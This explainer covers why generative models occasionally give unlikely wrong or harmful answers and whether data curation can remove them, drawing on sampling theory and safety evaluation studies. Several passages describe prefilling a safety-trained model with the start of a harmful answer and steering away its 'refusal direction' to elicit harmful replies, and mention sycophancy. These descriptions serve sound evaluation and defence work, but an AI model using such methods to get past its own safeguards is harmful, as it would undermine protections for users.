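# Rare-path failures in generative models: whether curating training data can eliminate unlikely wrong outputs

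## Output distributions, their tails and what counts as a rare-path failure

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples to produce new material of a similar kind, such as text or images. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text. Given an input, called a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each reply it could give, and the software that runs it draws one of them. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Two people who type the same question can therefore receive different answers, and a model that almost always answers the question correctly may occasionally get it wrong.

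Developers can deal with such answers by checking replies before users see them, connecting the model to a reference library or asking an expert to review the result. They can also change the training data, by removing bad examples or using only one field's text. Changing the data is appealing because a model trained only on true and decent text might be unable to produce anything else. Whether that is so depends on how the training data affects the probabilities of the model's outputs, and on what counts as a failure.

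### From tokens to answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the reply so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a special token ends the reply. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the reply so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.985 and "Sydney" 0.01, with the remaining 0.005 spread over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would produce "Canberra" every time. But Russinovich and colleagues note in *The Price of Intelligence*, an *ACM Queue* article, that applications seldom use greedy decoding and instead sample from the probabilities to get varied text. In this example, sampling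 would produce "Sydney" about once in a hundred draws.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt c and a reply of n tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.13. At 0.9 per token, the probability is below one in a billion. The tail of an output distribution consists of the individually unlikely outputs, and for long replies it holds nearly all the probability. Most of the tail is harmless because it contains the right answer in many different wordings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups replies by meaning, so that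 "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

A user cares about the combined probability of all the bad replies, however many wordings they come in:

p(c) = the sum of P(x | c) over every reply x that counts as a failure on prompt c.

The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability of a query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

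Diffusion models, a common type of image model, start with random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the prompt, to produce a picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so these models also have an output distribution. A prompt that usually produces a normal hand will sometimes produce one with six fingers.

### How training sets the probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict or reproduce that data, processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular manner of answering. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. It includes fine-tuning, which is further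 training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

Data curation means choosing, removing, rewriting or repeating training examples to change what a model does, and it can happen at either stage. In filtering, a classifier or blocklist flags examples and the developer removes them. Building a specialised model takes selection further, since the developer trains or fine-tunes it mainly on data from one field, such as medicine or law. One example is a general-purpose model fine-tuned on a large collection of radiological images.

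*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that curating pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Russinovich and colleagues argue that false answers and breaches of safety rules are fundamental to how language models work and have no simple fix. Both positions can be true, because a change in the data could lower a failure rate a thousandfold and still leave it above zero.

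### Rare-path failures and two neighbouring cases

Failures come in two broad kinds, false and unethical. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends insulin for severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which insulin would lower further. An unethical answer might be a working guide to writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Every line of the guide may be accurate, so a developer who removed only falsehoods from the training data would have no reason to expect the model to stop producing such guides.

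A rare-path failure is a wrong or unethical output that the model gives with low probability on a prompt it usually handles well. For example, a medical chatbot asked for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult might answer four grams, the standard figure, in 9,999 draws out of 10,000, and fourteen grams in the remaining one. A user who asks again will almost certainly get the right answer, and a tester who asks a few dozen times will probably conclude that the chatbot answers the question correctly.

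A model's most likely answer can also be wrong. Asked whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, an imagined chatbot says yes in 95 draws out of 100, because the misconception is common in its training text. Asking again usually gives the same wrong answer, and greedy decoding always does. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish models that are consistently wrong after training on erroneous data from models whose answer changes with the random draw. In their example of the second kind, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

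The other neighbouring case is an unusual prompt on which the model usually fails. For example, the paracetamol question might reach the same medical chatbot misspelt and mixed with lines of computer code, and the chatbot might answer fourteen grams in eight draws out of ten. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) isolated this case by using greedy decoding, which fixes the reply to each prompt. They generated strange prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, then estimated how often a prompt set off an extremely long or repetitive reply. Some prompts did so for all ten open-weight models they tested. The researchers point out that the resulting probabilities apply to these artificial prompts and do not predict how often ordinary users would see such replies.

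An overall failure rate of one in a million may mean that every prompt fails once in a million draws, or that one prompt in a million fails every time. Both are possible because the overall rate is the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all prompts, where w(c) is the share of traffic that prompt c makes up and p(c) is the probability of failure on that prompt. Only repeated draws on the same prompt can distinguish the two cases. The difference probably also matters for curation, since correcting a misconception in the data is a different job from removing a one-in-10,000 error on a question already answered correctly in the data.

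A wrong answer can also be in the tail without being a rare-path failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which a leading open-source model was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each date may have been unlikely on its own, but the model mostly failed on this prompt.

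The same question can be worded as many different prompts, which also makes rare-path failures harder to identify. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two language models had answered wrongly and asked each one again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if some variant produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for answers that vary from draw to draw. Few of the semantic illusions would count as rare-path failures, because the right answer was usually the unlikely one. The median question in that group got a correct answer on only 17% of paraphrases with one model and 13% with the other.

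Repeated sampling of the same prompts suggests that rare-path failures are widespread. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small open-weight models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. The most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the replies, and with so many draws even a tiny rate of false alarms would inflate these figures, though the low result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms do not explain most of the rise. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* reports that lowering the temperature, which makes sampling favour probable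 tokens more strongly, reduced failures on fixed prompts but did not eliminate them.

### Small probabilities at large scale

Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures, because the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of answers. At an average failure rate of one in a million, a service that gives a million answers a day will fail once a day on average, and a service that gives two billion will fail 2,000 times. This holds even if some prompts are far riskier than others.

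If each answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million answers a day produce one failure a day on average, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With two billion answers a day, the chance of a day without any failure is practically zero.

Two billion is a realistic volume. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, from more than 700 million weekly users. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting over a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

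Measured failure rates are also well above one in a million. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automatic graders to score real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They counted 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and 3.7 replies per 100,000 that broke the rules on self-harm. At two billion replies a day, the lower rate would mean 74,000 cases a day. This figure only illustrates scale, since the sample left out business customers and several other kinds of traffic. The rates also combine rare-path failures with failures on prompts that the model routinely gets wrong.

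Jones and colleagues show that a failure can become likely over many prompts even when it is unlikely on each one. If n prompts have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can approach 1 while every p stays tiny. Evaluation sets usually hold only hundreds or thousands of prompts, so a model may pass its tests and then fail in the first days of use. How much that matters depends on the failure. A few thousand wrong film dates a day are a nuisance, while a single usable recipe for a poison gas may be unacceptable.

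### Eliminated, rarer or shifted

A change to the training data can eliminate a kind of failure, make it rarer or shift it, and each of these effects needs its own evidence.

Eliminating failures means bringing p(c) to zero on every prompt within some stated range. Sampling alone cannot establish this, because a model with a very low failure rate will usually produce no failures in a test either. It would take evidence about how the system works, either a proof or a design that rules out the bad answer, such as a program that can only choose among replies a pharmacist has approved. Ordinary language models have no such design. Softmax, the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Many applications discard the least probable tokens before sampling, but they do so without regard to truth or ethics. When a developer says that curation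 has eliminated a failure in an ordinary language model, this can mean at most that the rate is now below some figure, which the developer ought to state.

To show that failures have become rarer, an evaluator needs to compare the model before and after the change, using the same prompts, the same standard of failure and enough samples to rule out chance. The evaluator should test more than one wording of each question, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator should also count abstentions, cases where the model declines to answer, because a model that declines every question gives no false answers.

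A shifted failure becomes rarer on some prompts, subjects or error types but more common on others, so evaluators have to test areas where nobody expected trouble to detect it. In the ChatGPT figures from Williams and colleagues, replies that assisted violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while hateful replies rose from 17.8 to 39.0. False claims of real-world experience became less common, and misleading statements about the use of tools roughly tripled. These changes don't show that better data in one area caused worse behaviour in another, because much besides the data can change between releases, and for many categories the rate varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models.

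Whether a shift is worth accepting depends on who uses the model. Suppose curation cuts failures on medical questions from ten per million to one, but raises failures on legal questions from one per million to four. For a service with 80% medical and 20% legal traffic, the overall rate falls from 8.2 per million to 1.6. For a service with 20% medical and 80% legal traffic, it rises from 2.8 to 3.4. A single average published by the developer would mislead at least one of these services.

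Tracing any of these results to the training data also requires a controlled experiment. The experimenter has to train models that differ only in their data, preferably several on each dataset, and then measure both the failures that the new data targeted and those it did not.

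## How sampling arrives at an unlikely wrong answer

The same token-by-token process produces both the paracetamol chatbot's right answers and its rare wrong dose. In the simplest case, the sampling software picks a token to which the model assigned a low probability. The model then computes all later probabilities from text that includes that token.

### Scores, softmax and temperature

Softmax computes the probability of token i from the model's scores z₁, z₂, …, z_V for the V tokens in its vocabulary:

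pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)).

Softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. This property motivated the search for alternatives to softmax in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019). A token whose score is 6.9 below the top token's has about a thousandth of its probability, and one 13.8 below has about a millionth.

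Developers adjust the result with the temperature, a number T by which the software divides every score before it applies softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them all to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 one token has probability 0.999 and another has 0.001. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the unlikely token's probability falls to about one in a million. At 1.5 the exponent is 2/3, and it rises to about 1%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore makes the same error roughly 10,000 times more common, with no change to the model.

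The effect is larger when many tokens share the tail. If 10,000 tokens split that 0.001 equally, their combined probability at temperature 1.5 is about 18%. The software would then pick one of them every five or six tokens on average, and the text would become incoherent.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, observed this sort of collapse. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of thirteen open-weight models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a ten-option multiple-choice test, while the other seven lost at most 10. Most of the lost answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion, and the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. Default temperatures are usually between 0.6 and 1.0, so ordinary users should seldom see the collapse. With only 50 questions per test and three runs at each setting, the experiment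 could not have detected an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

### How one token redirects an answer

The ACM Queue article by Russinovich and colleagues gives the example of a model that answers "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and then invents an explanation of why it isn't. The "No" might have a probability of one in 10,000, but a false explanation can be almost certain to follow, because people who write "No" usually go on to justify it. The whole wrong answer is then nearly as likely as the "No" alone.

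Most tokens affect only the wording of an answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls tokens that change the outcome "forking tokens". For example, a model asked for the current British head of state may first write "The current year is", and whether the next token is 2021 or 2024 can determine which monarch it names.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examined what ChatGPT and GPT-4 do after a wrong first word, using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 opened with yes or no 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%, before any working. After a wrong opening, both models went on to justify it. GPT-4 said 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but when asked in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor, it correctly said no. When checked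 separately in this way, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications and ChatGPT 67%.

The researchers used greedy decoding, and the two models got most of the questions wrong, so the wrong opening was usually the most likely one. These were therefore not rare-path failures. But a model computes the next token from the same text whether the previous token was likely or unlikely, so a wrong "No" drawn by chance should lead to the same kind of justification. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the error rates sharply, although a mistake in the reasoning could lead to further mistakes.

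Larger and newer models enter such paths less often but seem to leave them less easily. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models of several sizes. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in a model with eight billion parameters. But an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the eight-billion-parameter model.

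Difficult topics could produce such clusters without any snowballing, so Chakrabarti also intervened directly. Where the model's probabilities diverged from a stronger model's, the intervention lowered the probability of tokens with an unusually large difference between the two. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, across six models. Later errors were also harder to detect with semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement between sampled answers that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect hallucinations. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that followed another one than for the first in a run.

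### How small risks add up over a long answer

Longer answers give a model more chances to start down a wrong path. Suppose each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one, independently of the others. The chance that a 500-token answer goes wrong is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500, or about 0.5%. For a 2,000-token answer, it is about 2%.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of calculation treats all tokens alike. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and argue that a few such tokens decide whether an answer is right. If only 45 of the 500 tokens could start a wrong path, the failure rate would be 0.045%. They also point out that models sometimes correct an earlier mistake, which the simple formula ignores. Their account combines other researchers' findings, and they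 acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all its parts on one test.

Experiments with long, exact tasks provide evidence against the argument about key tokens. In *LongProc* (2025), most models made more errors per entry as their outputs grew longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models that had to repeat a simple step stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, after which accuracy dropped faster than it would if errors were independent. These tasks are the least favourable case for the argument because every step must be correct.

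For an ordinary answer, the failure rate depends on how many points there are where sampling can go wrong and how risky each one is. A single point with a 0.5% risk gives about the same total as 500 points with a 0.001% risk each, but it would probably be much easier to find and correct with better training data.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 69% of the instructions, but to only 2% when made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of the effect of safety training can therefore come from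 the opening words alone.

The researchers then did the reverse and started the safety-trained model's replies with the first words of a harmful answer. Without these words, the model had produced no harmful replies. With five tokens supplied, 42% of its replies were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57% were. The token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models also differed mainly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

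The product rule for probabilities shows how this can happen. If h is a harmful reply to a prompt x, and h₁ is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make a compliant opening very unlikely while barely changing how often a harmful answer follows one. Suppose a compliant opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a harmful answer follows it half the time. A single reply then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful, but someone who draws 10,000 replies, as Angell and colleagues did, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

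Qi and colleagues partly repaired the second factor with new training data. They fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful instructions, and in half of the training steps the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42% to 3%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57% to 4.5%. An attack that sampled randomly under varied settings still succeeded on 11% of the instructions, down from 55%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell by about two points.

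*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that training changes the later tokens of a reply very little because they follow so readily from the earlier ones. A different training method can change the later tokens more. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

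### Cutting off the tail

If unlikely tokens cause the wrong answers, an obvious remedy is truncation sampling, which discards the least probable tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few and more when it is spread out.

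In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and introduced nucleus sampling. Sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text, including a news report about stranded whales that mentioned an invented creature called an "umidauda". They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but collectively too common. Greedy decoding instead got stuck in repetition in 74% of its passages. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 reduced repetition to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% in human text.

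*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later offered an explanation for why models overrate unlikely tokens. A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers much shorter than its vocabulary, and computes every token's score from that list. It therefore can't set each score independently, and some tokens get more probability than they should. Earlier researchers had named this limit the softmax bottleneck.

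Finlayson and colleagues also proved when a cut-off works. If the model never underrates the logarithm of any token's true probability by more than δ, it can't overrate any token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). Discarding every token at or below that value therefore removes all those whose true probability is zero. But it can also remove many legitimate tokens. If δ = 0.1, the model gives every token at least 90% of its true probability, yet the cut-off discards every token that the model rates below about 9.5%.

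The "true" probabilities in this proof are those of internet text, which stands in for language in general. That text includes false sentences that people often write, so even an ideal cut-off would keep them.

Models can also give a wrong token too much probability because it is common. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that models fall back on the most common tokens in their training text when a prompt gives few clues, as when "In the Louvre, we can find the" is changed to "In this world, we can find the". Larger models generally did this less.

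Truncation matters less for current models at ordinary settings. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), the largest instruction-tuned models varied their output too little compared with human text. La Rosa found that no truncation method beat plain sampling at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 on the models whose accuracy held up. At 1.3, other models collapsed into endless or unfinished text, and truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that it mainly prevents gibberish.

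Truncated sampling can remove some rare wrong answers. On the question about Australia's capital, nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 keeps only "Canberra", because its probability of 0.985 exceeds the threshold. Top-k sampling with k = 40 keeps "Sydney" and makes it very slightly more likely, because rescaling raises the probability of every surviving token.

An unlikely answer does not have to contain an unlikely token. Suppose a wrong answer requires ten particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.3. Its overall probability is about six in a million. Yet a cut-off that removes only the least probable 5% at each step would keep all ten tokens, because it applies to each token separately, not to the whole reply.

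Some researchers have replaced softmax with functions that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero, such as entmax in *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) and sparsemax in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026). These functions assign the zeros to the lowest-scoring tokens, so a falsehood that scores well can still be sampled.

### Always taking the likeliest token

Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation because it keeps only the most likely token at each step. It would help the paracetamol chatbot, as long as the most likely token at every step leads to the right dose. On the Great Wall question, where the misconception is the most likely answer, it would make the mistake certain.

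Large comparisons show little overall gain from removing the randomness. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents. Temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave fewer fabricated answers in 53% of the combinations. With long documents, some models fell into endless loops up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports no significant difference in complete recall between temperatures 0 and 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions.

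In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), by contrast, accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. The experiment used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so added randomness could only lower accuracy. On a full set of questions, randomness also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

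Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable text, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Among replies to the same prompt, probability did not reliably indicate which were correct.

Greedy decoding also discards rare correct answers. Training data often contains more old information than new, so a model might give an outdated answer 97% of the time and the corrected one 3%. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 would both make the corrected answer impossible. Without randomness, a developer can't sample several answers and choose the majority answer, a technique that raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points in an experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues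 cite.

### What this means for training data

Decoding rules can only adjust the probabilities that training produced. Standard training raises the probability of each token that appears in the data, which lowers the others because probabilities add up to 1. The downward push on an unwanted token's score is proportional to that token's current probability, so it is a thousand times weaker at one in a million than at one in a thousand. Good data can therefore keep making a wrong path rarer, but more and more slowly, and softmax keeps its probability above zero.

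Temperature also affects how much rarer the path becomes. Suppose better data cuts the chance of a wrong turn at temperature 1 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement, with one dominant alternative as before. At temperature 1.5, the chance falls from about 1% to about 0.05%, only a twentyfold improvement. Developers who report gains from curation should measure them at the temperature their users will get.

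Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information from a model, has the same limit. Such training can look successful under greedy decoding, but sampling can still produce the information. In an example from *Leak@k* (2025), once the first token of a sensitive answer was sampled, the model assigned much higher probability to the tokens that followed.

Training data also affects whether a model recovers from a wrong token. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from text people wrote, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as one reason errors compound. A developer who deletes every document containing a mistake also deletes those where the writer notices and corrects it.

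Qi and colleagues' recovery examples worked because they contained the beginnings of harmful answers, so a filter for harmful text would probably have removed them. Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar method for factual errors, fine-tuning on a wrong solution followed by an apology and the right solution, but did not test it.

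## Measuring failures too rare for an ordinary test

Suppose a developer retrains the paracetamol chatbot on better data, draws 10,000 answers from it and finds no wrong doses. If the true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

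If a model gives 10,000 answers without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300,000 failures in a billion answers. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion faultless answers, more than ChatGPT's daily traffic. The limit shrinks as the number of answers grows but never reaches zero, so no finite test can show that a change to the data has eliminated a failure.

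The limit also applies only to what the developer sampled. If all 10,000 answers were to one prompt, it covers only that prompt. If each answer was to a different prompt picked at random from real traffic, it covers only the average failure rate across that traffic.

Comparing two models takes even more answers. An evaluator needs about 470,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that new data had halved a failure rate of one in 10,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure rare failures without waiting for them to occur.

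### Ten thousand answers to each request

The simplest approach is to sample many replies to the same request. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the results for all five models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
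|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy figures are based on very few failures, since 1.6% of 313 requests is five requests and 0.3% is one. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. A developer who compares two training datasets using few samples could likewise choose the wrong one.

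If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies at a fixed rate, that rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have pushed Olmo-3-7B above 17.9%. False alarms at that rate would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, provided the judge treats all the models' refusals alike.

A request that gets a harmful reply only once in 100,000 draws still has about a 10% chance of counting towards the last column, so that column is not a failure rate. Even 10,000 draws give only a rough estimate of a small probability. Ten harmful replies in that many draws are compatible with any true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

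### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling gets more information from each reply. The evaluator draws replies from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P be the original model and Q the altered one, and let h(x) be 1 if reply x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The per-prompt failure probability is the sum of P(x | c) × h(x) over all replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x | c) leaves the sum unchanged:

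p(c) = the sum over x of Q(x | c) × [P(x | c) / Q(x | c)] × h(x).

This is the average of the bracketed ratio times h(x) for replies drawn from Q. The evaluator therefore draws k replies x₁ to xₖ from Q and computes

estimate of p(c) = (1/k) × the sum over i of [P(xᵢ | c) / Q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies, the altered one fails half the time, and both produce the same mix of bad replies when they fail. Each bad reply is then 0.0002 times as likely under the original model as under the altered one. In 500 draws from the altered model, about 250 are failures, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of draws from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

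The estimate is right on average for any Q that can produce every failure P can produce, but with a poor Q, individual estimates can vary widely. The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as P. Every ratio would then equal p(c), so one draw would give the exact answer. Building this Q would require knowing in advance which replies are failures, so evaluators have to approximate it.

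Angell and colleagues built their approximation by activation steering, which means changing the values a model computes internally. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and called the difference between the two sets' average internal values the "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction makes the model comply more often.

Strong steering produces more harmful replies, but they are less like the original model's. The mismatch grows with the length of the reply, because the ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the two models differ by 5% on every token in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 17,000 after 200 tokens. The researchers limited this by blending the two models' token probabilities and by handing the reply back to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, every token's ratio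 is exactly 1. Switching early probably weakens the effect of steering only slightly, since Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the opening tokens. The researchers chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by searching on a tenth of the requests.

Most estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The researchers calculated that steering was about 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

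They also tested the method on false answers, using 20 questions written to elicit made-up information. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that does not exist. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it could find no reliable information and sometimes described the animal. Another 20 questions were written to elicit sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

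The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary draws produced no failures, so the comparison covers only failures common enough to appear in that many draws. Some of their estimates are far too low for ordinary sampling to confirm, including one of about five in a trillion for Phi-4.

### How well the savings hold up

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested importance sampling again on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were 31% too low for disinformation requests, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. These failures were fairly common, at 0.25% to 3.8% of replies, so the method could offer little benefit. The steered model also seems to have been badly tuned, since it gave harmful replies to disinformation requests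 in 2.3% of draws, slightly less often than the unsteered model. The result therefore shows more about how much importance sampling depends on finding a good altered model than about how well it can work at best.

Their own method generates many replies in parallel from the unaltered model, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal state. It then copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting each reply's weight so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped. On the same three categories, it was off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

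Liu and colleagues got less reassuring results when they tested their method on rarer failures. They used a small model trained on children's stories. The model continued one opening with a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates from the better versions of the method were within 5% of this rate. But the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average estimate, so a single run could be far off.

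They also changed the definition of failure after sampling, as a developer might after discovering a new kind of harm. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, importance sampling gave a rate 58% too low, while most versions of their own method stayed within about 2%. Importance sampling erred because the altered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. For the same reason, an altered model built to produce the failures that a filter targeted will tend to miss shifted failures, the new ones that the filter caused.

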